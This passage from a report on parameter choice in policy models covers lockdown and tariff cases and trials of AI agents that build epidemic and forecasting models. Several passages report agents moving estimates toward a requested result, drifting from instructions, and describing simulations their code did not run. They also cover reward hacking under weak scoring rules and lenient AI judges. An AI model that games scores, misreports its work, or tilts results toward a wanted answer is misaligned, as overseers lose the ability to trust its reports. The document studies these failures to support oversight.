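Chin and colleagues also accuse the Imperial team of selective reporting. They point out that the team had been using the movement data and both models before the *Nature* paper appeared, and that the paper reported only the model more favourable to lockdown. It is documented that the team had two models and published one, but Chin and colleagues had no record of how the team decided, so they could only infer that it chose the model because of its result.

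The Imperial modellers did consider movement, and in correspondence with Chin and colleagues they proposed a model that combined it with lockdown but left out the other measures. In *Reply to Discussion by authors of Mishra et al*, Mishra says a later model of local areas in Britain left out movement data because they had produced large swings in the estimates that later case counts did not always reflect, and because they arrived late. Those reasons cannot explain the earlier choice, but they are specific enough for a reviewer to test by putting the movement data back in.

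Two of the Imperial modellers, Seth Flaxman and Samir Bhatt, also commented on a separate paper that had found no clear benefit from mandatory stay-at-home orders. *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) quotes Flaxman's complaint that journalists treat a noisy study's failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. Bhatt explained that the team had calibrated its first model to deaths because early British testing covered only suspected cases in hospital, so case counts lagged behind infections. He also faulted the paper for ignoring how close together governments had introduced their measures, a problem that affects the Imperial model too.

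Other comparisons suggest that results often depend on the choice of model, but that some conclusions hold across models. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, tested two existing models and six variants, partly by how well they predicted outcomes in countries left out of the fitting. Closing schools and universities together was consistently highly effective, and stay-at-home orders had a modest effect. The Imperial paper had concluded nearly the opposite on both. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to American data and got quite different estimates. Methods without a comparison group tended to give larger estimates, because people were changing their behaviour voluntarily at the same time. Müller, Padberg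 and colleagues, in *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects*, re-analysed the German government's official evaluation with nine statistical methods.

An overseer can make such comparisons only if she can run the model. Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, tried to reproduce 100 randomly chosen modelling papers and the 100 most cited ones, using whatever each paper's authors had provided.

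| | Random 100 | Most cited 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors shared code | 19 | 48 |
| Fully reproducible | 4 | 11 |
| Partly reproducible | 8 | 22 |

Missing code was the main obstacle to reproducing results. When the code was available, Henderson and colleagues could reproduce at least one result in about two thirds of the papers. Journal rules helped less than one might expect, since only 18 of the 34 papers in journals that required a statement on code availability had a working link. A paper's results may be right even if they can't be reproduced, and reproducing them doesn't show that the modeller chose the parameters fairly. But without the code, nobody outside the team can find out which other parameter values would have fitted.

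### The thermometer and the filing cabinet

Economists argued about these problems long before the pandemic. In the 1980s Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built models of the whole economy and set the parameters from long-run averages and studies of households, instead of estimating them all from the series they wanted to explain. They then simulated an economy hit only by productivity shocks and concluded that these shocks could account for about 70% of the fluctuations in American output since the Second World War.

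Kydland and Prescott (1996) defended calibration in *The Computational Experiment* by comparing a model to a thermometer. A thermometer maker marks the levels for freezing and boiling water, then uses the instrument to measure unknown temperatures. A modeller similarly sets the parameters so that the model reproduces a few known facts, then uses it to answer a different question. Modellers should not aim to match every data series, because every model simplifies.

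In the same journal issue, Lars Hansen and James Heckman (1996) replied in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration* that economists have no ready supply of reliable estimates to draw on. An estimate of how men's working hours respond to a temporary wage rise depends on the sample and the researcher's other assumptions, and it may mean something different in a model with a single representative household. Hansen and Heckman also wanted modellers to report how uncertain their answers were. Martin Eichenbaum (1991) had already done this for the 70% figure in *Real Business-Cycle Theory*, and found almost no evidence in the data against 5% or 200%.

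The thermometer comparison is weakest for policies that no country has tried, which are the ones governments most want answers about, because nobody can check the model's answer the way a thermometer maker can check the marks between freezing and boiling. Calibration still helps an overseer if the modeller fixes every parameter from a named outside source before running the policy, since she then has less room to search for values that give a preferred result than if she adjusts them afterwards. She has more room when there are more published estimates to choose from.

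### How much a future dollar counts

Climate policy has the best-known dispute over a single parameter. Most of the damage from carbon emissions lies far in the future, so a model has to convert it into today's money with a discount rate. Economists often use

discount rate = ρ + η × g

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η measures how much less an extra dollar matters as people get richer, and ρ is how much less future people's welfare counts simply because it comes later.

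The *Stern Review* (2006), which Nicholas Stern led for the British government, used 0.1% for ρ, 1 for η and 1.3% for growth, giving a discount rate of 1.4% a year. William Nordhaus used 1.5%, 2 and about 2%, giving 5.5%. $100 of damage a century from now is worth $25 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's.

Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review*, put Stern's values for ρ and η into the DICE model of climate and the economy, and the recommended carbon price rose roughly tenfold. Nordhaus then kept ρ at 0.1% but raised η until the model again matched market returns, and the carbon price returned almost to its original level. Market returns determine the sum of the two terms in the discount rate but not ρ and η separately, much as early case counts determine only τ − γ. But the pairs that matched market returns gave nearly the same near-term advice. An overseer therefore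 needs to worry about non-identifiable parameters only when the values that fit the data lead to different policy advice.

Stern and Nordhaus both explained their choices openly. Stern argued that it is wrong to discount people's welfare because they are born later, while Nordhaus wanted the model to match how people actually save and invest. More data could not resolve that disagreement. Robert Pindyck's *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) argues that the choice of discount rate is arbitrary, that the assumed damage from high temperatures has almost no empirical basis, and that modellers have so much freedom that the models are close to useless for policy. His argument concerns what a modeller could do with that freedom and doesn't establish that Stern or Nordhaus worked backwards from a carbon price.

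An agency can at least show readers how the choice of discount rate affects its estimate. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency published three estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020: $120, $190 and $340, for discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% respectively.

### The 2025 tariff formula

Few policy models are as short as the one behind the "reciprocal" tariffs that the United States announced on April 2, 2025. The Office of the US Trade Representative published this formula for the tariff that would eliminate the American trade deficit with a country:

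tariff = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is how strongly imports respond to their price, and φ is the pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in the price importers pay. The Office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the tariff equals the deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%.

For φ, the Office cited research by Alberto Cavallo, Gita Gopinath, Brent Neiman and Jenny Tang on earlier American tariffs. They had found that pass-through was low for retail prices but nearly complete, about 0.95, for import prices. Neiman objected publicly that the Office should have used 0.95 in the formula, which would make the calculated tariffs about a quarter as large.

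The deficit with Vietnam was about 90% of imports, which gave an announced tariff of 46%. With φ at 0.95, the formula gives 24% before halving and 12% after. For the European Union, the announced 20% would have fallen to about 5%, so the 10% minimum would have applied.

The value of ε was also debatable. The Office acknowledged recent evidence that ε is near 2 in the long run and described its choice of 4 as conservative. If ε is 2 and φ is 0.95, their product is 1.9, and the tariffs would be a little over half the announced level, instead of the quarter that results when ε stays at 4. A reviewer who corrects only one parameter can therefore still produce a selective answer.

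The parameter values and the mismatch with the cited research are public. Many commentators inferred that officials wanted the simple ratio of deficit to imports and picked two numbers that would cancel. The exact cancellation makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. An overseer could have rejected φ = 0.25 without knowing why officials chose it, because the cited source did not support that value.

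### Finding the other values that fit

The most direct check is to compare the reported policy answer with Coker and colleagues' tethered hacking interval, which here is the range of answers from all parameter sets that fit about as well as the reported one. In the epidemic example, infectious periods from 3 to 12 days give required cuts from 38% to 71%. A report that recommends 38% has used the value most favourable to keeping schools open, so its reader should ask what evidence supports 3 days. There may be good evidence, since values that fit equally well need not be equally plausible. The overseer should also decide what counts as "about as well" before seeing the policy answers, so that they can't influence her decision. Multiverse analysis extends the same idea from parameters to every choice in an analysis.

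Modellers often vary one parameter at a time instead, which can miss the problem entirely. Suppose an analyst starts with an infectious period of 5 days, then changes it to 10 and leaves τ at 0.4. The growth rate rises to 0.3, the model no longer fits, and she rejects 10 days as inconsistent with the data. The model would have fitted perfectly had she also lowered τ to 0.3. The problem gets worse with more parameters. If ten parameters can each vary over a range, the possible combinations can be pictured as a ten-dimensional cube. Changing one parameter at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills only 0.25% of it.

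Profile likelihood avoids this mistake. The analyst fixes the parameter of interest at one value, refits the other parameters, and records how well the model fits. She repeats this across the parameter's range and plots the results. A sharp peak means only a narrow range of values fits the data well. In the epidemic example the plot is flat, because for every infectious period some τ reproduces the growth exactly. As a rule of thumb, the 95% interval includes every value whose log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, is within 1.92 of the best. An overseer can also ask for a profile of the policy answer itself, to check directly whether the data rule out a required cut of 67%.

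Testing on held-out data helps less here than it does with regressions, because the 5-day and 10-day models predict identical case counts for next week as long as policy stays the same. A good forecast is therefore no evidence that the modeller has the right parameters for predicting the effect of a school closure.

### Tracing an answer to its calibration targets

Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, offer a way to find out which data drive a calibrated model. Their sensitivity matrix is

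−(G′WG)⁻¹G′W

Each calibration target has a gap between the model's value and the observed one. G records how much each gap changes when each parameter rises slightly, and W records the weight the analyst gave each target. The matrix computed from G and W gives approximately how much each estimated parameter would move if one of the targets were slightly off. A reader who distrusts a target can estimate the effect on a parameter by multiplying her guess at the target's error by the corresponding entry, without refitting the model.

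Suppose the epidemic model has two targets, a growth rate of 0.2 per day and an infectious period of 5 days, estimated from contact tracing. Using the matrix, we find that an extra day of infectiousness raises the required cut by about 5 percentage points, while an extra 0.01 in the growth rate raises it by only 1.25 points. A reviewer with one afternoon should therefore spend it checking the contact tracing estimate. The approximation holds only for small errors. For five extra days, it gives a rise of 25 points, while the true rise is 17. If the analyst drops the contact tracing target and keeps only the growth rate, G′WG has no inverse and the calculation fails, which is a sign that the parameters are not identified.

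These calculations do not test the model's purpose. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues (2013) proposed a broader review, sensitivity auditing, in *What do I make of your latinorum?* The auditor looks for assumptions that nobody has discussed and checks whether the modeller understated the uncertainty in the inputs to keep the output from becoming too vague to use. She also asks whether the model answers the right question and whose interests it serves. In the tariff formula, varying ε and φ would not test the assumption that the United States should have no trade deficit with any individual country. Sensitivity auditing relies on judgement, so two auditors may disagree, but it covers modelling choices that are not parameters.

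### Agents have not faced this test

No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents calibrate a simulation towards a policy answer that somebody wants. The nearest evidence comes from *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026), which describes agents that can run and calibrate epidemic models. The study did not give the agents a preferred answer, but values that the prompt left open, such as vaccination rates and the size of a temporary cut in contacts, differed from run to run. Agents in Allen and Peterson's experiment readily moved a regression estimate towards a requested result, so it would be surprising if agents never used their freedom over such values to do the same.

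Researchers could easily build this experiment by simulating an outbreak with a known infectious period and giving agents the early case counts and a folder of studies that report periods from 3 to 12 days. They would tell some agents, chosen at random, that the ministry hopes to keep schools open, tell others that it hopes to close them, and tell the rest nothing about its hopes. If the first group chose shorter infectious periods than the second, the random assignment would mean that the difference had to come from the stated preference. Imperial's critics and the tariff's critics had no such comparison.

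## Trials of agents that build epidemic and forecasting models

Several research groups have built agents that write, calibrate and run epidemic models with little human help. Their trials have mostly measured whether the agent produced a working model, how much it cost and how well its output fitted past data. A model can do well on all three measures even if an analyst chose a parameter to please a ministry. It is harder for such a model to do well in trials that score the agent on data it has not seen, but these trials work for only some of the questions a ministry asks.

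### Checking the structure before the code

*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiAgent, which turns a written scenario into a calibrated simulation. The scenario might specify which age groups get a booster and how well a new variant escapes immunity. Before any coding, a language model draws a flow graph, in which boxes are states of health and arrows are the permitted moves between them. If the scenario says that immunity fades, the graph needs an arrow from recovered back to susceptible.

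EpiAgent rejects graphs that break fixed structural rules. It then compares the graph with the scenario and requires an epidemiological reason for every arrow. A coding agent writes the simulator only after the graph passes. EpiAgent then fits the simulator to recorded infections and deaths, using a procedure the coding agent cannot change. Further checks reject any fitted model in which a group contains a negative number of people or cumulative deaths fall over time, even though some of these models fit the data very well.

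When Datta and colleagues removed the graph check, wrong graphs led to wrong projections in more than 87% of cases. The remaining cases are more worrying for an overseer, because flexible parameters can let a model with the wrong structure produce a plausible curve, and a reviewer who sees only the curve would have no reason to object.

Datta and colleagues also ran six scenarios, combining three booster policies with two levels of immune escape. Infections fell as vaccination increased and rose with immune escape, which they take as confirmation that the models handle policy changes correctly. This is a weak test, because almost any sensible model would produce the same pattern, and it doesn't check whether the effects are the right size. EpiAgent had also already checked whether results differed between scenarios as intended, and it keeps only models that pass, so the remaining models look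 consistent whether or not they are right. If a booster campaign would achieve little, this filter might discard a model that correctly showed that.

### A finished study for $1.57

In *EpidemIQs*, Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues (2025) organised agents into five teams that search the literature, build a model, simulate it, analyse the output and write a report. An average study cost $1.57 and took about 20 minutes, compared with the 38 hours they estimate a person would need.

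Samaei and colleagues ran their system 20 times on each of five questions. The questions were theoretical, such as why a chain of transmission breaks, and did not require calibrating a model to a real outbreak. Every run produced a complete report. Human experts judged that 79% of the runs reached a correct conclusion and supported it with simulations. The rate was about 90% on the two questions they had used while designing the system and averaged 73% on the other three.

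For comparison, the researchers gave the same tools and instructions to a single agent running on one of two OpenAI models. Human reviewers and an AI judge scored samples of the finished reports out of 10.

| System | Runs judged successful | Average human score | Average AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpidemIQs | 79% | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1 | 22% | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Single agent, o3 | 26% | 5.7 | 8.4 |

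The AI judge ranked EpidemIQs first but gave high marks to everything. On a question about targeted vaccination, neither single agent found the right threshold in any run, yet the judge gave their reports 7.9 and 8.4. Some of the o3 agent's reports also described repeated random simulations when the code had run a single deterministic one. An agency that uses an AI judge to screen reports should give the judge the code and check how often it rejects reports known to be wrong.

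Even EpidemIQs' answer to the vaccination question appears to be wrong. In that question, each case infects four others, people have three contacts on average, and the vaccine goes only to people with exactly ten contacts. Samaei and colleagues report that vaccinating 11.25% of the population stops the epidemic. In the standard theory, a person with k contacts contributes k(k − 1) to the spread, and the population average here is 4 × 3 = 12. Vaccinating a fraction f of the population removes 10 × 9 × f, so the reproduction number becomes

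(12 − 90f) / 3

This equals 1 when f is 10%. The 11.25% figure comes from dividing by 3 − 10f instead of 3, which treats vaccinated contacts as if they could still catch the disease. The error is small and on the safe side. Simulations well above and well below the threshold would look the same with either number, which may be why nobody noticed the error.

### What a valid configuration leaves open

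In the Epydemix Agent Framework, built by Gozzi and colleagues, the agent writes less of the code. A registry lists each parameter with its unit, default value and permitted range. The agent writes a short configuration file that declares the population, dates and parameter values, and the software checks this file against the registry before it computes anything. Tested library code then runs the model and saves the results, with the configuration that produced them, in an output bundle that a reviewer can open and rerun.

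Gozzi and colleagues compared agents with and without the framework in 50 sessions on five modelling tasks. They measured time, cost and the amount of text generated, but not whether the answers were right. The framework roughly halved the cost of a task that required calibration followed by a projection. It raised the cost of a task that tried 18 starting dates for a school closure by 81%, because it saved every date as a separate run with its own settings and random seed. An auditor could use those records. Without the framework, agents kept the full results for each date in only three of five sessions.

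A separate vaccination study shows how much a valid configuration can still leave to the agent. The prompt described a new virus in Italy and fixed the reproduction number, the length of infection, the vaccine's efficacy and the number of available hospital beds (55,000). It asked for a slow rollout at a "low" daily rate, a rapid one at a "high" rate, and a combined strategy with a "moderate" rate and reduced school and workplace contacts for "a few months". The agents chose the numbers for these strategies. Gozzi and colleagues ran the study four times with the framework and four without it.

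| Strategy | Peak beds, with framework | Peak beds, without framework |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rollout | 78,223 to 87,318 | 73,630 to 87,849 |
| Rapid rollout | 1,090 to 45,161 | 11,187 to 34,872 |

Without vaccination, all eight runs peaked between about 95,000 and 99,000 beds, so chance in the simulation explains little of the range in peaks under rapid rollout. Three of the agents with the framework took a high vaccination rate to mean 1.0% to 1.3% of people a day, and their peaks stayed below 3,200 beds. The fourth chose 0.5%, and its peak was 45,161 beds.

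Gozzi and colleagues point out that all eight runs reached the same conclusion about capacity, that the rapid and combined strategies stayed below 55,000 beds and the slow rollout did not. But the ranking of the two successful strategies changed. In the run they print in full, the agent simulated vaccination at 1% a day, found that rapid rollout beat the combined strategy "on every metric", and advised investing in speed first. In the run with 0.5% a day, rapid rollout must have had the higher peak, because the published mean and standard deviation imply that the combined strategy stayed below about 33,000 beds in all four runs. A ministry concerned about hospital beds could therefore have received opposite advice depending on how the agent interpreted the word "high".

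The agents also chose when to restrict contacts. With the framework, they simulated the epidemic without vaccination to find its peak, then placed the restrictions around that date. In the printed run, the restrictions start three weeks before the peak. A government would have only an uncertain estimate of the peak date during an outbreak, so the projection may overstate what the restrictions could achieve.

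The framework's range checks would catch a negative vaccination rate, but they would accept either 0.5% or 1.3%. In Italy, those rates mean vaccinating about 300,000 or 770,000 people on the first day. A ministry that wanted to justify closing schools would prefer the lower rate. But the configuration file puts the rate on a single line, where a reviewer can see it and ask what evidence supports it. The ministry could do better by fixing the rate in the prompt or asking for results across the whole plausible range.

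### A holdout opened after the search

An overseer can test a forecast more directly, because the outcome eventually becomes known. The agent in *EpiGuard* (2026), an early-warning system for infectious disease, chooses among more than 30 forecasting models by comparing their performance on past data. This is a specification search, though one aimed at accuracy. The chosen model's score on past data will usually overstate how well it will forecast. Testing the model on a holdout, which is data kept from the analyst until the search has ended, shows by how much.

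Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tried this with an agent that combined 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The simple average of such forecasts is famously hard to beat. The agent worked with four files:

- instructions that set the goal and the rules
- a script that it could edit
- an evaluator that it could not edit, which ran the script on past data and returned its error
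- a log of every attempt

The agent changed the script, ran the evaluator, logged the result and kept the change only if the error fell. Shin ran three searches on data up to the end of 2016, with 661 attempts in total. Shin assembled the holdout data, for 2017 to 2025, only after the searches had ended, and then scored each search's final method on it. The table compares each method's error with that of the simple average. The p-values are from tests of whether the method was more accurate than the average on the holdout.

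| Search | Attempts | Error on search data | Error on holdout | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | −14.2% | −5.5% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 228 | −49.0% | −18.9% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 201 | −19.2% | +8.9% | 0.85 |

Two of the three methods still showed gains, each about two fifths of its original size. Neither gain is statistically significant, but with only 36 quarters of new data, a real improvement could easily miss the threshold. The third method did worse than the simple average, but 3.8% better when Shin rebuilt the older data from current statistics, so its result depended on another choice about data.

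People overfit too. With settings chosen in hindsight, an earlier method by Diebold and Shin cut the error by 7% on the old data, but the same settings raised it by 6.5% on the new data.

The log also showed that the agent had drifted from its task. Its instructions were to tune one method without combining it with others, but they also encouraged combinations and radical approaches if it got stuck. All three searches eventually moved beyond tuning. The second ended with a ranking of forecasters and a correction that subtracts 80% of the latest error. Without that correction, its gain on the holdout falls from 18.9% to 1.0%. An evaluator that scores any script that produces forecasts cannot enforce a rule such as "stay with this method", although it can enforce "use only past data" by withholding later data.

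### Why a sealed holdout works, and how it wears out

An agent that keeps the best of 200 scores selects for both skill and luck with the quarters it was scored on, and on average only the skill carries over to new quarters. The difference between the scores on the old and new quarters therefore gives a rough estimate of the luck, provided the new quarters are no harder to forecast.

The final script from Shin's first search shows how a search can select a setting that scored well by luck. The script weights forecasters by their errors over the last two quarters, raised to the power of −14. The agent settled on 14 after trying powers from 2 to 20, and there is no obvious economic reason for that number.

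The argument holds only if nobody used the holdout to choose the method. Suppose luck typically moves a method's holdout error up or down by 6%, and an analyst has many methods that are no better than the simple average. If she tests one method on the holdout, her expected gain is zero. If she tests five independently and keeps the best, she can expect an apparent gain of about 7%, which is more than Shin's first search achieved. With 20 methods, the expected gain rises to about 11%. This can happen even if the agent never sees the data, because an analyst who tells it only that the last version failed and it should try again has passed on information from the holdout.

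Someone other than the analyst should therefore keep the holdout data and count how often the analyst tests against it. Shin's results are open to the same effect, so anyone who adopts the second method because it did best of the three should expect a gain smaller than 18.9%.

The language model's training data may also have included information from the holdout. Shin's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which may have learned about growth after 2016, including the collapse in 2020, and removing a file from the agent's folder does not remove that knowledge. Shin acknowledges this and calls the holdout a guardrail and not proof. The first two methods did even better relative to the simple average when Shin left out 2020, so memory of that year is unlikely to explain their success.

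### Scoring forecasts before the outcome exists

Testing forecasts of future events avoids the memory problem. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports a real-time test of one system during the 2025–26 American respiratory season. A language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and the model then writes variations on earlier programs. The researchers combined the resulting programs' forecasts into one each for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). They compared these with the combined forecasts of expert teams whose predictions the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects.

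The machine-generated forecasts consistently matched or beat the experts' combined forecasts. Nobody could have selected a program because it fitted the winter's admissions, since they had not happened yet. The result is the strongest evidence so far that an agent's search can find models that work outside the data it searched, although it covers only one season in one country.

Tests on past seasons are more prone to information leakage. Hospitals report late and agencies correct their counts, so a test that uses the corrected figures gives the program information no forecaster had at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) is about this problem. A good combined forecast can also include programs that forecast poorly on their own. In a retrospective test of an earlier tree-search system, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level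 empirical software* (2025), nine of the generated COVID-19 models did worse than a simple baseline.

The scoring rule also matters, because an agent will exploit a bad one. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) evaluates forecasts of hospital admissions with the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges and penalises ranges that miss. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range, and lower is better. If 1,300 patients are admitted, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400, and a wider range of 600 to 1,400 scores 800. The full score averages over ranges of several widths and includes the error of the median forecast.

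Martinson and colleagues found that scoring on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which an agent improves its score without doing the job better. A likely reason is that large states dominate the score on the ordinary scale, so a program can do badly on small ones without lowering its score much.

An overseer should also ask for a separate score for each part of a forecast. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the agency correctly expected the combined peak for the three diseases to be within 20% of the previous season's, but the individual diseases did not behave as its experts had expected. Errors for individual diseases can cancel out in a combined forecast, and a health agency that buys vaccines for each disease needs the separate forecasts.

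### Policies that nobody adopted

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) separates three tasks that are easy to confuse. In real-time forecasting, the model predicted the autumn 2020 wave without information about what the government would do next. In policy-conditioned validation, the model is given the measures the government actually took. Counterfactual projection estimates what would have happened under other measures.

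The first two tasks can be scored against observed outcomes, but the third cannot. If a government closes schools in November, nobody will observe that November's hospital admissions with schools open. A good record in the first two tasks is only weak evidence of accuracy in the third, because models with non-identifiable parameters can make the same forecast and still give different estimates of the policy's effect.

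*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily readers could mistake a projection for a measured result. The system uses a neural network trained on weekly data from American states to predict an epidemic's next step under a given set of measures. A language model agent proposes measures, and the network simulates their effects. The system also stores lessons from earlier simulations and uses them to adjust later decisions. For the Omicron wave of early 2022, the paper reports that the agent's policies cut hospitalisations over eight weeks by 59.3% in simulation, compared with the measures states had actually taken.

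No state adopted the agent's policies, so the 59.3% is the network's estimate of what they would have achieved. The agent also developed its policies with feedback from the same network. If the network overestimates the effect of some measure, the agent can learn to recommend that measure, and the network will then score the recommendation highly.

Memon and colleagues recognised this risk and reran policies in a second simulator, but only for their synthetic COVID-19 and influenza datasets. For COVID-19, the agent's cut was 22.0% in the learned network and 25.5% in the second simulator, and all six methods ranked in the same order in both. For influenza, the full system beat the language model alone by 10.6% on a final-week measure, though its advantage over the whole period was smaller than for COVID-19. These results are good evidence that the agent was not merely exploiting quirks of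 the networks trained on synthetic data. But the second simulator had generated the data in each case, so the agreement mainly shows that the networks had learned to imitate it. The 59.3% figure could not be checked this way, because it came from real American data, which no simulator had generated.

Other results in the paper cast doubt on the precise size of the cut. Under the policies that states did adopt, the network's average error at the Omicron peak was equivalent to a factor of about 1.5. The stored lessons raised the estimated cut from 48.0% to 59.3%, but according to an appendix, the network overpredicted Omicron hospitalisations and one lesson helped by shrinking its estimates. Memon and colleagues do not separate this correction from the effect of better policies, so some of the extra 11 points may not represent patients kept out of hospital. The estimated cut also depends on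 the choice of simulations. Without the lessons, the agent's cut in the second COVID-19 simulator was 18.3% in one set of runs and 36.5% in another.

In that simulator, the language model reduced hospitalisations by 36.5%. On the same runs, a fixed rule that used measures of about the same average strictness reduced them by 21.4%. This comparison is more convincing than the size of the agent's reduction. The agent seems to have gained from better timing and targeting, at least in simulation.

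A ministry can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a measure by introducing it in randomly chosen regions first and comparing them with the regions still waiting, as long as infections do not spread much between the two groups. The ministry could have the agent submit its projected difference between the groups before the rollout begins and score it afterwards. It could not do this for a lockdown that starts nationwide on the same day.

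## Audits of policy research written by people and by agents

Few ministries can randomise a policy's rollout or wait years for its outcome, so most judge a finished report by checking its data, code and reasoning. Researchers have run such checks on thousands of economics papers, including a thousand that agents wrote from start to finish. They found many mistakes, but even in a report without mistakes, the analyst may have picked the one result they liked out of a hundred.

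### Human work in leading journals

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports reanalyses of 110 recent articles from 12 journals that require authors to share their data and code. Small teams of researchers reran the original code, then changed choices they considered debatable. They reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. After these changes, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same sign, but the rate depended on what the team had changed.

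| What the team changed | Share of significant estimates that stayed significant |
|---|---|
| Control variables | 78% |
| Estimation method | 76% |
| Sample | 64% |
| Measure of the outcome | 45% |

The 45% comes from only 96 reanalyses, all in economics. Still, a reviewer with time to request one extra regression would probably learn more from a different measure of employment than from another control variable.

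The other 28% of estimates were not necessarily p-hacked. If a new control lowers a t-statistic from 2.1 to 1.9, the p-value rises from 0.036 to 0.057 and the result loses significance at the 5% level, though the estimate may hardly have changed. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the published one, which suggests that many of the losses were of this kind. But more experienced teams found lower robustness, so a more experienced group would probably have overturned more results. The teams also chose which alternative specifications to run, and the organisers warned them against p-hacking in reverse by searching for ones that make a result disappear.

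The automated audit by Schwartz and colleagues flagged discrepancies in the main text or appendices of 3,460 of 4,452 articles (78%) from the five leading economics journals. This percentage is a poor guide to how many conclusions are wrong, because an article can contain hundreds of numbers. If each of 200 numbers has a 0.75% chance of not matching, 78% of articles will contain at least one mismatch. The audit's result is therefore compatible with the finding that teams could reproduce most claims. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.

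The same workflow also removed single units of data to see how much the estimates changed. In 963 of 1,908 articles, dropping one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A change of that size matters less if the estimate was already close to zero. But it would make an elasticity of −0.04 positive or more than double the implied job loss. An analyst who can justify excluding one state as an outlier may be able to get the result she wants.

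A mismatch can also be the checker's fault. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. With the three best agents, the new coefficient had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. According to an article in The Economist, which Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, problems in the AI's work and in the human work caused the discrepancies about equally often, and the human share was larger with better models. An agency whose agent reports a mismatch should therefore find the line of code that caused it before accusing anybody.

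Mistakes and selection are also connected. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation a coding task in which a simple error was easy to make. They randomly varied whether the error led to an expected or a surprising result. Applicants were more likely to catch the error when the result was surprising. If researchers behave the same way, the errors left in finished reports will tend to support what the analyst expected, even if every analyst is honest and runs only one regression.

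### The bunching test

To look for selection across a large set of papers, auditors usually run a caliper test, which checks for bunching of results just past the significance threshold. If nobody selects results, t-statistics from many studies should become gradually rarer as they get larger, with no jump at 1.96. The auditor counts the results on each side of the threshold within a narrow window, say from 1.76 to 2.16. Without selection, roughly 50 of 100 results in the window should be above 1.96, and 60 or more would be above it only about 3% of the time. With ten results, six or more would be above it 38% of the time, so a small agency's annual output may be too little to test.

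Brodeur and colleagues' teams reanalysed 110 articles. The number of published t-statistics jumps sharply just above the threshold for statistical significance, but this jump doesn't appear in the reanalyses, where the share of significant results also falls from 53% to 43%. This comparison is unusually convincing because both sets of results test the same claims on mostly the same data, so the jump is unlikely to come from the kinds of questions economists study.

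The jump may have come from authors searching for significant results, or from editors and reviewers rejecting papers that narrowly missed the threshold. In *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues treat these as separate problems because they need different remedies. A health agency that wants to know whether its own analysts search for significant results can avoid part of this ambiguity by testing every report they produce, including unreleased ones.

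Coarse rounding can create false bunching by giving many different results the same t-statistic. Suppose a table shows a coefficient of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.02. The auditor divides them and gets exactly 2, just above the threshold. But the unrounded coefficient could be between 0.035 and 0.045 and the standard error between 0.015 and 0.025, so the true t-statistic could be as low as 1.4 or as high as 3.

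In *Methods Matter* (2020), Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes reported that p-hacking was common in studies using difference-in-differences, which compare the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. Kranz and Pütz (2022) adjusted for rounding in a comment on the paper, and the evidence of p-hacking at the 5% threshold disappeared for these studies. In their reply, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes called the difference-in-differences result their "shakiest finding" and noted that their other results had held up.

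The test also misses some searches. The methods blog Data Colada compared two imaginary literatures in which p-hacking had raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%. Only the one with slow p-hacking showed bunching. An auditor using the test would have called the other literature more trustworthy, although it contained just as many false findings.

Whether p-hacking causes a jump in p-values just under 0.05 also depends on when the analyst stops searching. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) considers analysts who stop once they reach significance and analysts who run every specification and report the smallest p-value. The second kind of search causes no jump, because the threshold plays no part in choosing the result. An agent can easily search this way by running its whole budget of specifications before picking one.

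Like other checks built on significance, the test is no help against a search for a null result or with most simulations.

### A thousand papers from Zurich

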